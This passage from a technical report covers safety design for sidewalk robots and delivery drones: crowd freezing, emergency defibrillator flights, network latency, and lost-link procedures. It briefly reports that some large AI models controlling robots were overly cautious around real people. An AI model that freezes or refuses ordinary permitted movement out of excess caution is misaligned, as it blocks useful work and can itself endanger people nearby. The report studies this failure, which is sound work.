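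A planner can also meet a single risk limit while some people bear much more of the risk than others. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) finds that risk generally differs between an automated vehicle's perspective and that of other road users, so a vehicle that minimizes its own risk may increase theirs. Geisslinger and colleagues score the total risk, the inequality between people's risks, and the worst possible harm to anyone. Without measures like the last two, a planner could keep the average risk low while sending every robot down the same convenient street, concentrating the risk on the people there.

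### When stopping causes the collision

How a robot ranks its mission against people's safety matters because it can't always avoid the choice by stopping. Serve calls a full stop its robots' "fail-safe state", but one of these stops led to a collision in West Hollywood on September 12, 2025.

Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter along the sidewalk when a Serve robot repeatedly moved into his path. In KABC's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), Chaney says that when he finally passed the robot, it cut him off and stopped, and his scooter hit the back of it. He says it then backed into him. According to the website Suggest, Serve denied that the robot had reversed and said its abrupt stop was a safety feature.

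In Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), a reprint of a Los Angeles Times report, Serve conceded that its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and yielding to them had instead made the robot get in Chaney's way. The company said the robot then sensed a pedestrian nearby and stopped completely, just as Chaney was accelerating to get around it. Chaney said his chair had malfunctioned ever since.

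The prediction failed, but the robot stopped as designed. The stop was dangerous because someone was behind the robot. Streeter writes that Serve's robots brake at about 0.5 g, much as pedestrians and bicycles do, and react well before a person could. People typically take up to a second to respond when attentive and up to two when distracted. Suppose a robot and a scooter are both moving at 2 meters per second and can brake equally hard. A rider who takes one second to react travels 2 meters before braking, and will hit the robot if following more closely than that. Faster braking would protect people in front of the robot but increase the danger to people behind it.

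A robot that stays stopped can also trap someone. In an earlier case, a sidewalk robot stopped on a curb cut, the ramp between sidewalk and road, and blocked a wheelchair user who was crossing the street. The company briefly withdrew the robot. In interviews, people with mobility disabilities told researchers they felt they had to compete with robots for space. Robotics practitioners told researchers that companies often deal with accessibility only after something goes wrong. Within days of Chaney's collision, someone filmed another Serve robot blocking a fire truck in Hollywood.

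Serve Robotics now promises in *Our commitments to accessibility* that its robots will yield to people with mobility aids or pull off the sidewalk, so that nobody has to move out of a robot's way. This is a better safe state but harder to reach, because the robot has to recognize the person and find somewhere to go.

A drone that gives up its mission has to land, which can endanger people below. Amazon lists sudden high winds and cell tower outages among the reasons for an early landing. Its drone descends slowly while cameras and radar check for people, animals and obstacles, and it looks for another spot nearby if the first isn't clear. If a drone is over a dense suburb two minutes from base, flying home might be safest for people as well as best for the mission.

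If the software counts stopping as risk-free, a machine that strictly ranks safety above its mission will stop whenever every movement carries some risk, which is nearly always the case on a busy sidewalk. Designers therefore need to estimate the risk of stopping as they would for any other action, based on where the machine is and who is nearby.

### The freezing robot problem

Robotics researchers have studied this failure in crowds for more than a decade. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) defines the *freezing robot problem* as a robot halting or making unnecessary maneuvers because its surroundings have become so complex that the planner judges every way forward unsafe.

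Someone walking at 1.4 meters per second could, in two seconds, be anywhere within 2.8 meters of where they are now, an area of about 25 square meters. A planner that avoids everywhere a person could be must treat that whole area as blocked, so even a few people can leave the robot no clear path.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues studied the problem in a university cafeteria, as described in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, an earlier paper on the same experiment. Their robot had to travel 6 meters through the lunchtime crowd in a 20-square-meter space between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. They put a sun hat on it because customers had barely noticed an earlier, slimmer version. Over about three months, the team completed 488 runs, some with one of several planners and others with a person driving the robot remotely.

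The best cooperative planner modeled people as adjusting their paths to make room, as they do for each other, and it performed about as well as the human driver. The planner that didn't model this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one. Leaving cooperation out can therefore make a planner both slower and less safe.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even a robot that knew everyone's exact path could freeze or swerve widely if it didn't expect people to respond to it. For example, two people walking side by side might fill a corridor, but they would normally move apart to let a third person through.

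*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) notes that large collision penalties during training can encourage a robot to freeze. Its method rewards the robot for keeping a comfortable distance from people, but gives that reward less weight as the crowd gets denser. In simulations with up to 21 pedestrians in a 3-by-3-meter arena, the robot reached its goal in more than 99% of runs, and 86% of runs succeeded without a collision. A standard geometric method called ORCA was very safe but froze far more often. The new method's collision rate would be intolerable on a real sidewalk, so the trade-off between avoiding collisions and avoiding freezing remains, at least in crowds this dense.

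*HiCrowd* (2026) takes a gentler approach: the robot follows people who are already going the same way. This significantly reduced freezing in tests, and the researchers also ran the robot in a public museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka. Newer planners can freeze too. Zhu and colleagues found that some of the latest foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data, were overly cautious when real people were present.

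Planning for cooperation works because most people can step aside. But a wheelchair user on a narrow sidewalk may have nowhere to go, and a blind pedestrian may not know that the robot's plan depends on them moving. Researchers can easily miss this problem in crowd experiments. The robot needs to recognize when someone can't cooperate, and then give way itself.

### When the mission could save a life

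A delay matters far more when a drone is carrying a defibrillator than when it is carrying a meal, because the patient could die. *Application of Technology in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation, a Narrative Review* reports that the success of defibrillation falls by about 10% for every minute after the heart goes into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that pumps no blood. Drones can bring an automated defibrillator that a bystander can use before an ambulance arrives. *Advancements in Public First Responder Programs for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes a simulation of Stockholm and the surrounding countryside in which drones arrived before the ambulance in 32% of urban cases, saving 1.5 minutes, and in 93% of rural cases, saving 19 minutes.

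Real flights have shown that much can go wrong after the drone arrives. Schierbeck and colleagues (2023) reported on 72 flights to suspected cardiac arrests in Sweden. Arrival times for both the drone and the ambulance were available in 55 cases, and the drone arrived first in 37 of them, by a median of 3 minutes and 14 seconds. Only 18 of those 37 patients were in cardiac arrest. Bystanders attached the defibrillator to six of them, and it shocked two, one of whom was alive 30 days later.

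*Drone-delivered automated external defibrillators in prehospital emergency care* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the defibrillator's arrival from a successful shock. In *The impact of drone delivery of an automated external defibrillator*, 12 members of the public practicing on a manikin stopped chest compressions for a median of 116 seconds to fetch the defibrillator and deliver a shock.

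Suppose a defibrillator drone could take the shortcut from the earlier example. In Sweden, 2 flights in 72 led to an early shock. If saving 60 seconds adds 10 percentage points to the chance that such a shock works, the shortcut produces one extra successful shock per 360 flights. It causes one extra injury per 101,000 flights, so the benefit is about 280 times as likely as the harm. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two shocks, chest compressions slow the patient's decline, and not everyone whose heart restarts survives. Even so, it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds for the shortcut to do more harm than good.

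A weighted planner would take this shortcut if its score included the patient's chance of survival. A limit of 1 in a million would still forbid it. Under the strict order, the drone should stay on the ground if *R(x)* covers only injuries that the drone causes, but it should fly if *R(x)* also covers the patient's death. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which Shakerinava and colleagues cite as a precedent for strict ordering, also forbids harm through inaction.

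The case for accepting more risk to bystanders is mostly numerical, but it also has a precedent in ambulances, which are allowed to run red lights. Anyone living under the route might also be the next patient, so a resident who didn't know whether they would end up as the patient or a bystander would do well to accept the extra risk.

But a bystander under the drone hasn't agreed to the risk and probably gains nothing from that flight. About half the calls in which the Swedish drones arrived first were false alarms, so the extra risk often achieved nothing. Operators would also be tempted to stretch the category to include routine prescriptions, which are "medical" too. And a health service might save the same minute without endangering anybody, by opening another launch site or putting more defibrillators on walls.

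Even an emergency mission needs its risk justified beforehand. Rees, Howitt and colleagues (2021) prepared a formal safety case for flying a defibrillator by drone beyond the pilot's sight in Wales (*A simulation study of drone delivery of Automated External Defibrillator (AED)*). But the mission can reasonably change what the drone does when something fails. In a scenario the Flight Safety Foundation wrote for NASA, a defibrillator drone loses its connection to the ground and completes the delivery under pre-set procedures.

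The arguments support raising the limit for emergencies, but not removing it. A public authority should set the higher limit in advance, and it should apply only when an ambulance dispatcher has requested the flight. Once the drone has delivered the defibrillator, the ordinary limit should apply again for the flight home.

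## Deciding what must run on the machine and what may run in the cloud

A risk limit protects people only if the system enforces it in time. A server can run a far larger model than a robot can, but a person near the robot may have moved by the time the server's answer arrives over the command link. Designers must therefore determine which decisions can wait for that answer.

### A procedure for dividing up the decisions

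A designer can start by listing every decision the machine makes during a mission and answering four questions about each:

1. How soon does the answer have to arrive?
2. Who could get hurt if it arrives late?
3. How much computing does it need, and does it need information that no single machine has?
4. What does the machine do while it waits?

Researchers rarely specify whether a robot should hold its pose, continue its last command or retreat to a safe state while its AI model computes, according to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on general-purpose AI models.

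The survey also gives a rough formula for how old the robot's information is by the time it acts:

delay ≈ number of calls × (model time + tool time + network time)

If a decision takes three calls, each with 2 seconds of model time, 0.5 seconds for software tools and 0.1 seconds on the network, it takes 7.8 seconds in total. The network accounts for only 0.3 seconds of that, so a faster connection would barely help. The designer should calculate the total using times from a bad day, because a system that meets its deadline on average can still miss it often.

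If the remote answer could miss the deadline and waiting is dangerous, the machine has to decide for itself. If there is plenty of time and the decision depends on the whole fleet, it belongs in the cloud. A remote supervisor suits decisions that call for human judgment, provided the machine can wait safely. Here is how that might work out for delivery drones and sidewalk robots, with illustrative deadlines:

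| Decision | Deadline | Harm if late | What it needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a motor or keep balance | Milliseconds | The machine falls | Very little computing | Machine |
| Stop for a person | Tenths of a second | Collision | A fast detector | Machine |
| Check the drop zone | A few seconds | The parcel hits someone | An image model | Machine |
| Pick an emergency landing spot | A few seconds | The drone hits someone | Live images and a map | Machine, from sites the cloud chose before takeoff |
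| Cross at a dead traffic light | Tens of seconds | A blocked road | Judgment about traffic | Machine, with advice if it can wait safely |
| Avoid a closed street | Minutes | A late parcel | Reports from other robots | Cloud |
| Keep planned flights apart | Minutes, before takeoff | A mid-air collision | Every operator's routes | Cloud |
| Suspend service in a city | Minutes | Stranded machines block streets | Weather, requests from officials | Remote supervisor |

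Some decisions can't be made well enough and quickly enough either on the machine or in the cloud. A robot may need a large model to understand a hazard but have only enough time to run a small one. The designer then has to change the task, by slowing the robot down or keeping it off streets with that hazard.

### Turning a distance into a deadline

Suppose a robot is moving at 2 meters per second and can brake at 2 meters per second squared, and a person is walking straight toward it at 1.6 meters per second. Call the robot's reaction time *T*, counted from when its sensors could first detect the person to when the brakes start working. The robot covers 2*T* meters before it brakes. It then takes one second and one more meter to stop. The person keeps walking the whole time, so the robot needs this much clearance in meters:

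2*T* + 1 + 1.6 × (*T* + 1) = 2.6 + 3.6*T*

A robot that reacts in 0.05 seconds using its own computer needs 2.8 meters to stop, while one that waits 0.5 seconds for a server needs 4.4 meters.

The same formula shows how long the robot has to react at a given distance. It has 0.39 seconds if it first detects people 4 meters away, and 0.11 seconds if they can step out of a doorway 3 meters away.

Harder braking doesn't remove the distance added by a slow reaction. At 0.5 g, the braking rate Serve gives for its robots, the clearance falls to 1.2 meters with a reaction time of 0.05 seconds and 2.9 meters with 0.5 seconds. The difference is still 1.6 meters, because each second of delay adds 3.6 meters however hard the robot brakes.

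Driving more slowly helps, up to a point. With the original brakes and 4 meters of clearance, a robot with a half-second delay can travel at up to 1.8 meters per second. With a two-second delay, the limit falls to 0.3 meters per second. At 2.5 seconds, the person covers all 4 meters before the robot starts to brake, so no speed is slow enough.

ISO/TS 15066, the specification with the pain limits for collaborative robots, contains a fuller version of this sum for "speed and separation monitoring", in which a robot slows or stops as people approach:

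separation = person's travel + robot's travel before braking + braking distance + reach + error in the person's position + error in the robot's position

The first three terms are the ones in the example. "Reach" allows for a hand or arm that gets past the edge of the detection zone before the sensors register it. If the last three terms add 0.3 meters, the robot needs 3.1 meters instead of 2.8, or 4.7 instead of 4.4. The specification assumes a walking speed of 1.6 meters per second when the system doesn't measure the person's speed. It covers industrial robots, but the geometry is the same on a sidewalk. The sum is cautious for most people, who would step around the robot, but not for runners or cyclists, who move much faster than 1.6 meters per second.

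Other machines have tighter deadlines. A Wing drone in cruise travels 13 meters in half a second. A humanoid's lean grows almost fivefold in that time, so its balance control can't sensibly run on a server.

### Delays and dropouts on the network

A round trip over a good 4G or 5G connection typically takes tens of milliseconds, so the average reply would easily meet a half-second deadline, but the rare late replies matter more. Suppose each robot has to ask a server about a person 60 times an hour, and one reply in a thousand misses the deadline (both figures are invented). One robot would react late about once every 17 hours, and a fleet of 2,000 robots working ten hours a day would do so 1,200 times a day.

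Late messages also tend to cluster, because a dead spot behind a tall building affects every robot that passes it. An operator therefore needs to know the longest gap on each street as well as the average delay across the city.

Sheh, Harriss and Geappen, in *Autonomous Aerial Drones Connecting Public Safety*, describe the connections that emergency services' drones rely on. Some newer models carry one or more SIM cards and use ordinary 4G and 5G towers. Most others communicate with a nearby controller over unlicensed radio bands, where they have no dedicated spectrum and compete with civilian traffic. Terrain and buildings can block radio signals, and a disaster can take out the cellular network when a fire department needs its drones. Logging in can also fail, because a pilot using a drone to restore communications after a disaster can't depend on a cell phone to receive the code that unlocks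 the drone.

Sheh and colleagues give a qualitative account, so an operator can't learn from it how often to expect a half-second delay. The operator has to measure that along its own routes and, for drones, at the height they fly.

### The San Francisco power cut

A remote answer can also come late when the network isn't the main problem. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless cars blocked streets. Some stopped short of the intersection with their hazard lights on, while others stopped in the middle of it and drivers had to swerve around them.

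Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened. The company's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for a remote confirmation check before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. That Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the gridlock. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

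Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 20 a minute (these numbers are invented too). At five requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 25 a minute, the team has a fifth less capacity than it needs, and the queue grows by five cars every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 15 minutes for a 30-second check, which is long enough to block traffic.

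Averages from normal days are therefore a poor guide to how long a remote check will take. An event that makes one machine request a check often makes all of them do so at once. Relying on the check also meant assuming that a waiting car is safe, which isn't true in the middle of an intersection.

Waymo doesn't say how many requests its cars made or how long they waited, so outsiders can't judge how far the system fell short. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should respond to a mishandled blackout by demanding some proof that the company can handle an earthquake.

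Waymo responded by moving part of the decision into the car. A fleet-wide update gives the cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The cloud is well placed to identify a district-wide power cut, while the car's own sensors can detect who is already in the intersection.

### How slow the large models are

Researchers have recently started letting general-purpose AI models control robots directly by writing out the numbers for each movement. Zhu and colleagues, in their paper on the LEASH safeguard, write that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 285 times as long per call as π0.5, a specialized robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. They attribute the figure to *Astranomy*, a 2026 technical report from the chipmaker NVIDIA by Yang, Khetan and Zhang, which tested both models on simulated pick-and-place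 tasks. GPT-6 Astra was slower in those tests but succeeded much more often.

A separate experiment gives almost the same ratio. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) timed the interval between the robot's latest observation and its next action on 74 matched tasks in simulation. The median was 31.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 0.11 seconds for π0.5, a ratio of 290. GPT-6 Astra's delay also varied far more, from 4.8 to 46.8 seconds across the middle half of tasks.

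In the sidewalk example, increasing the delay from 0.11 seconds to 31.9 seconds increases the required clearance from 3.0 meters to 117 meters, which is longer than a football field.

Most tests hide the model's response time because the simulator pauses until the model answers. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 trials, compared with 60.8% for the best earlier entry, but each call took 18.3 seconds. The paper describes the result as a measure of capability and says the model is "not a real-time controller." The robotics company Galbot used the same model to make a simulated robot walk for 30 seconds (Galbot Team, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, 2026). This took 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or 2.8 hours of computing. Physical robots also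 have to wait. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), real tasks could take about 20 minutes because the robot kept retrying and correcting its movements.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RT-Safe*, measured what happens when the world doesn't pause. They had eight AI models steer a simulated robot through city streets at 2 meters per second, the speed in the worked example. In one condition, the pedestrians and cars froze while the model computed its next move. In the other they kept moving. These are the results for the busiest streets:

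| | World pauses | World keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Runs that reached it without any safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.3 | 40.7 |

A conventional success rate would have shown no problem. The model with the fewest collisions in the paused world also wasn't the one with the fewest in the moving world, so a company that relied on paused tests could choose the wrong model.

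Letting the models reason for longer than the default increased collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per run. Anthropic's Fable model made 11% more progress per decision at higher effort than at medium, but took nine times as long.

The twelvefold increase in collisions probably overstates the danger to people. About 84% of the collisions in the moving world happened while the robot was waiting for its next instruction, and real pedestrians may be better than simulated ones at walking around a stationary robot. A better measure of the danger is the number of collisions while the robot was carrying out an action, which rose from 3.3 to 6.4 per run. That rise is consistent with the robot acting on outdated information. The models also had sole control of the robot. A fast on-board system that stopped for people would presumably have prevented some of these collisions, which is the main argument for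 having one.

### What robots can run on board

Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemini Robotics On-Device, its first robot model designed to run on the robot itself, in June 2025. The model controlled two-armed robots and could learn a new task from as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced three models in July 2026. The larger action model turns images and instructions into movements and can control an entire humanoid. ER 2 plans tasks that last several minutes and talks to people. On-Device 2, the successor to the first On-Device model, is a smaller action model that works without a network. It can adapt to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, only trusted testers can use it.

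Parada gives no figures comparing the speed or success rate of the on-board model with those of the larger one, so the announcement doesn't show how much capability a robot loses by running the smaller model. Parada says ER 2 can notice when someone comes too close and bring the robot to a safe stop. Google offers ER 2 through its online services, and a robot that used it that way would need a second, on-board way to stop.

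Specialized action models also do much worse than the big general ones on some tests. Dong and colleagues report that on December 1, 2026, the ten best entries in RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, all used a general-purpose AI agent. The leader succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 43.4% for the best system that mapped images and instructions straight to movements.

But RoboDojo favors reasoning. One task, for example, is to arrange digits into the largest possible number, and the simulator waits for an answer. Some top entries had also received hints such as the target's coordinates. On tasks that need precision, the ranking reversed, with GPT-6 Astra succeeding 4% of the time and DM0.5, a specialized model, nearly 17%. GPT-6 Astra also missed a moving object on a conveyor belt, which is the more relevant test for a machine near people.

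Smaller models may be closing the gap with large cloud models. The survey describes ZAP, a model small enough to run on one data-center chip, which matched GPT-6 Astra's 96.7% success rate on a set of real tasks. ZAP took 146 seconds per task and cost $0.29, compared with 397 seconds and $4.87 for GPT-6 Astra. Another model of the same size runs on a single RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card. LocalNav, a navigation model trained to imitate larger cloud models, already runs on the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer made for robots.

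Nearly all of this evidence comes from robot arms at tables. It shows that useful models fit on a robot, but it gives little indication of how well they would recognize a wheelchair user on a dark sidewalk.

### Arguments against more on-board authority

The deadlines are a strong reason to let the machine stop, swerve or land by itself. They don't determine how much else it should decide, and there are good reasons to leave some authority elsewhere.

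A small on-board model may react instantly to something it has misunderstood. Du and colleagues found that only 0.2% of GPT-6 Astra's failed actions involved the wrong object or the wrong order. Most of the rest were physical failures, such as a missed grip. This measure compares each action with the model's own stated intention, so it can't detect a bad intention. Still, it suggests that large models are much better at choosing what to do than at doing it, so a robot could consult one about the task and leave the movements to a faster system. This argument applies only to decisions that can wait a minute.

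More on-board authority can also mean less human oversight. Waymo's confirmation checks gave a person the chance to catch a mistake before a car drove into an intersection, and a car that requests fewer checks provides fewer of those chances. But oversight works only if the supervisor has time to look. A pilot watching 32 drones can only glance at each, so requiring the pilot to approve every evasive movement would delay the drones' reactions without adding much scrutiny. Supervisors can do more good by setting limits beforehand and reviewing what the machines did.

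If a hosted model makes a dangerous mistake, engineers can fix it once and every robot gets the fix the next time it calls the model. On-board software takes longer to correct, because each machine has to download the new version and some may be switched off or out of range, though the operator can refuse to dispatch any machine that hasn't updated. But a bad update to a hosted model also reaches every robot within minutes, whereas an operator can try new on-board software on a few machines first.

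Sidewalk robots operate within reach of strangers, who could open one and copy its model, extract its camera footage or replace its software. Feng and colleagues warn that altered control software can change how a machine physically behaves. They recommend hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands even if someone has tampered with the software. Keeping the decisions in the cloud leaves less on each robot to steal, but an intruder in the control servers could compromise every robot. Sheh and colleagues describe how attackers break into a contractor's network and use its access to reach their real target. Each robot should have its own encryption keys so that keys taken from one robot don't work on the others.

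Running the model in the cloud also reduces privacy, because the model receives pictures of people, rooms and documents with every decision. Dong and colleagues found that researchers had barely studied whether robots could keep those images private.

Weight and power are the hardest objections to on-board computing to answer. An RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts, which would drain a 1-kilowatt-hour battery in under two hours even if the robot never moved. A Jetson AGX Orin draws at most about 60 watts, so it could run on the same battery for almost 17 hours. On a drone, a heavier computer also makes a crash more dangerous. Ignoring air resistance, each extra kilogram adds about 450 joules to the energy of a fall from 150 feet, 13 times the Category 3 injury figure. A drone designer may therefore make people safer by choosing a lighter, less capable computer.

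Hosted models also cost money. At the prices in the memory experiment, a call to GPT-6 Astra cost about 4 cents, so calling it every 20 seconds for ten hours a day would cost roughly $74 a day per robot.

### Designs that split the work

Many of these objections are weaker if the machine and the cloud share a decision. A slow model can set a goal, such as "go around the left side of the café tables," while a fast on-board controller steers and stops for people. In Galbot Team's experiments, π0.5 moved the arm and GPT-6 Astra corrected its targets. The pair succeeded in 48% of the RoboDojo tasks tested and used 45% fewer tokens than GPT-6 Astra did when controlling the robot directly. Tokens are the units of text and image data that AI companies charge for. Another team in the survey by Dong and colleagues had a large model review every fourth action of a robot model instead of every action.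 This cut token use by almost two-thirds and increased the success rate.

The fast part can also determine when to call a slower model. In a system called AESOP, a quick on-board detector checks for anomalies and calls a large language model only when it finds one. Until the answer arrives, the planner chooses movements that keep a fallback available, such as a place to land. In tests, GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to assess each anomaly. A Wing drone in cruise would travel about 490 meters in that time, so it would need a landing site within reach throughout. If one isn't guaranteed, the drone should slow down, circle over a safe area or divert before calling the model.

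Commands from the cloud should carry an expiry time. If a server sends a robot a command to cross the street based on a picture taken eight seconds ago, the robot should discard the command and check the street again. The robot's and server's clocks must agree, and the command's age must be measured from when the camera took the picture, so that it includes the time spent sending and processing the image.

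A remote supervisor should be able to make a machine more cautious by telling it to slow down, wait or avoid a street, as long as the machine can choose a safe place and moment to comply. Commands that add risk, such as permission to cross, should take effect only if the on-board sensors also show that the way is clear. This keeps most of the benefit of human oversight, while late, mistaken or malicious commands can do much less damage. The on-board system must still judge correctly whether the way is clear, and it needs a safe course of action if the supervisor never responds.

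## Planning what the machine does when the connection is lost

A drone that loses its command link still has working motors, sensors and computers, and it follows the plan its operator gave it before takeoff. That plan has to cover how the drone detects the loss, how long it waits, where it goes, how it warns people and how a pilot takes over again. A good plan for a drone could be dangerous for a sidewalk robot or a hospital robot, so each kind of machine needs its own plan.

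### Detecting the loss and deciding how long to wait

The ground station typically repeatedly sends the drone a short message, called a heartbeat, and the drone acknowledges each one. If the exchange stops for long enough, the drone treats the link as lost.

The link can also fail in only one direction. *Automated Management of Small Unmanned Aircraft System Communications and Navigation Contingency*, a NASA paper by Jung and Nag, recommends one timer for when the operator stops acknowledging the drone's reports and another for when the drone stops receiving commands. NASA's 2019 trials used 30 seconds for the first and 300 for the second, after which the drone should land. A longer limit for missing commands makes some sense, because a pilot who can still see where the drone is can warn others about it.

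Operators and manufacturers set very different waits before a drone reacts to a lost connection. Edinburgh Napier University's drone manual sets the wait at 3 seconds. The drone then climbs to 20 meters if it is lower, flies straight back to its launch point, hovers for 15 seconds and lands. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* gives a default of 60 seconds for the company's drones. A short wait makes a drone turn back whenever it passes behind a tall building, while a long one uses up battery and leaves the drone unsupervised for longer.

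Waiting for the connection to return is more complicated when a parcel is hanging from the drone on a line. Two draft procedures by Andi Lamprecht are probably for DroneUp, an American delivery company, though this isn't confirmed. Both mention Uncrew, which DroneUp's *Introducing Uncrew* presents as the company's own software, and one mentions PRISM, the drone that DroneUp flies according to the FAA's *Final Environmental Assessment for DroneUP LLC Proposed Drone Package Delivery Operations*. DroneUp may never have flown with the timers in these drafts.

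In Lamprecht, *Link Loss (LTE)*, the drone waits 45 seconds after losing the connection and then checks its winch. If the winch is locked, the drone goes home. If not, the drone allows another 30 seconds for the delivery to finish, then orders the winch to reel in and waits 30 more. If the winch still hasn't locked after a total of 105 seconds, the drone lets the line run out and leaves, presumably so that a snagged line can't hold it. The autopilot has its own 5-second timer in case it loses contact with the drone's other on-board computer.

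### How a wait can make returning impossible

A fixed wait can be too long for the battery. Consider a drone 6 km from base with 420 seconds of flight left, making 15 meters per second over the ground into the wind. Flying home takes 6,000 / 15 = 400 seconds, so it has 20 seconds to spare. If it hovers for 75 seconds first, its remaining range is

(420 − 75) × 15 = 5,175 meters

The drone can no longer reach base, but it can divert to a landing site up to 5.2 km away. If it heads for base anyway, it will run out of power about 800 meters short, over whatever is there.

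This calculation ignores the extra power used in hovering, which can be large for a drone with wings. If hovering took twice as much power as cruising, the wait would use as much energy as 150 seconds of cruising and cut the range to about 4 km. Wind also affects the range. If the headwind were 5 meters per second, the drone could fly downwind at 25 meters per second and reach a site 8.6 km away, so the best place to divert to may be away from base.

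A better rule is to calculate the wait from the battery:

longest wait = flight time left − time to return − reserve

With a 60-second reserve, the result here is −40 seconds, so the drone should already have turned back. The drone can also head home immediately and try to reconnect on the way. If the link returns after 20 seconds, the detour adds about 40 seconds to the trip. If the link never returns, the drone has lost no time.

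### Continuing, holding, returning, diverting, landing and cutting power

Once the wait is over, a drone has six basic options:

| Response | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The landing area is close and reliably clear | Nobody can call off the flight |
| Hold | The link will probably return within seconds | The drone may be hovering in a dead spot |
| Return | The battery is sufficient and the way back is clear | Headwinds, or obstacles on a straight path home |
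| Divert | Base is out of reach | People may be using the landing site |
| Land at once | The drone can't fly safely for much longer | It comes down on whatever is below |
| Cut power | The drone is on the ground, or flying on would be worse than falling | It falls |

Continuing the flight can be the safest choice when a drone loses its connection. The FAA describes an operation with one pilot at each end of a flight corridor. If the drone permanently loses its link, it flies on to the landing area, where the second pilot is waiting. A delivery drone has less reason to continue, because nobody at the customer's house has checked the yard. Drones made by Skydio, an American company, continue an automated task while the timer runs, but hover if a pilot was flying by hand.

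Hovering in place can prolong a lost connection. CHIRP, a British incident-reporting program, published an account of a drone that lost its link as it descended behind a cliff. The pilot expected it to come home after a few seconds, but then realized he hadn't checked the lost-link setting, which was probably still on "hover" from earlier work on a boat. The drone stayed behind the cliff until its battery ran low and triggered a return, and the link came back as soon as it rose above the edge. Hovering makes sense when working from a boat, because the boat may have moved away from the launch point. The pilot's mistake was to keep the setting after the job changed.

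Returning to the launch point also carries risks. The 20-meter climb in Edinburgh Napier's manual clears most houses but not every tree or office block, so the pilot has to check the return path before each flight. The returning drone must also find its pad, often by looking for a printed marker. In *Visual Marker Search for Autonomous Drone Landing in Diverse Urban Environments*, Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that most marker-based methods assume the marker is easy to see. They built a simulation with varied streets, light and weather to test how drones search for it.

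Some plans include deliberately crashing the drone. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) describes a proposed delivery service to an offshore wind farm in which a drone in trouble returns home or, as a last resort, crashes into the sea. The paper rules out deliberate crashes for drones carrying aid into disaster areas, where nobody knows which ground is empty.

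These options also work in sequence. Baculi and Ippolito's *Onboard Decision-Making for Nominal and Contingency sUAS Flight* describes NASA software that keeps a drone on its planned route while it tries to regain contact with the ground. If it can't, the drone diverts to an alternate site chosen before takeoff. Losing contact with other drones is more urgent because the drones could collide, so the drone diverts immediately if the alternate site is within 200 meters and otherwise lands where it is. Baculi and Ippolito tested the software only in simulation, triggering the failures with on-screen buttons.

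### Choosing an emergency landing place from the air

A drone that diverts to a landing site on its list may find it occupied, for example by a football match. If the drone can't reach any listed site, it has to find a new one. The software typically starts with a map and discards everything beyond the drone's remaining range. It then uses camera images to sort the ground into categories such as grass, road, roof and water, and depth measurements to reject slopes and clutter. Finally, it removes places with people or vehicles, scores the remaining sites and checks the highest-scoring one again during the descent.

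Each check can catch hazards that another misses. A depth sensor alone would rate a road highly as a landing site because it is flat and open. A camera alone might accept a grassy bank that would tip the drone over.

Some researchers now ask a general-purpose AI model to make the choice. In *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025), one configuration using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 100% of the simulated scenes designed for the first experiments, each of which had one obviously safe place to land. The researchers then tested the same configuration in a more realistic simulated city, starting flights from points spread evenly across the map so that a few convenient places wouldn't dominate the results. They acknowledge that real cities are much harder. Roofs are cluttered, flat sidewalks have traffic beside them, and somebody can walk into a clear space after the drone has chosen it.

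The 100% figure therefore shows that the model can recognize a good site, but not how often it would accept a bad one. The rate of accepting bad sites matters more to people on the ground, and even a low rate per site can add up. Suppose a drone considers 20 sites, 18 of them unsafe, and its software wrongly accepts 2% of unsafe sites. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one unsafe site is 1 − 0.98¹⁸, or about 30%, although the drone might still pick a safe one.

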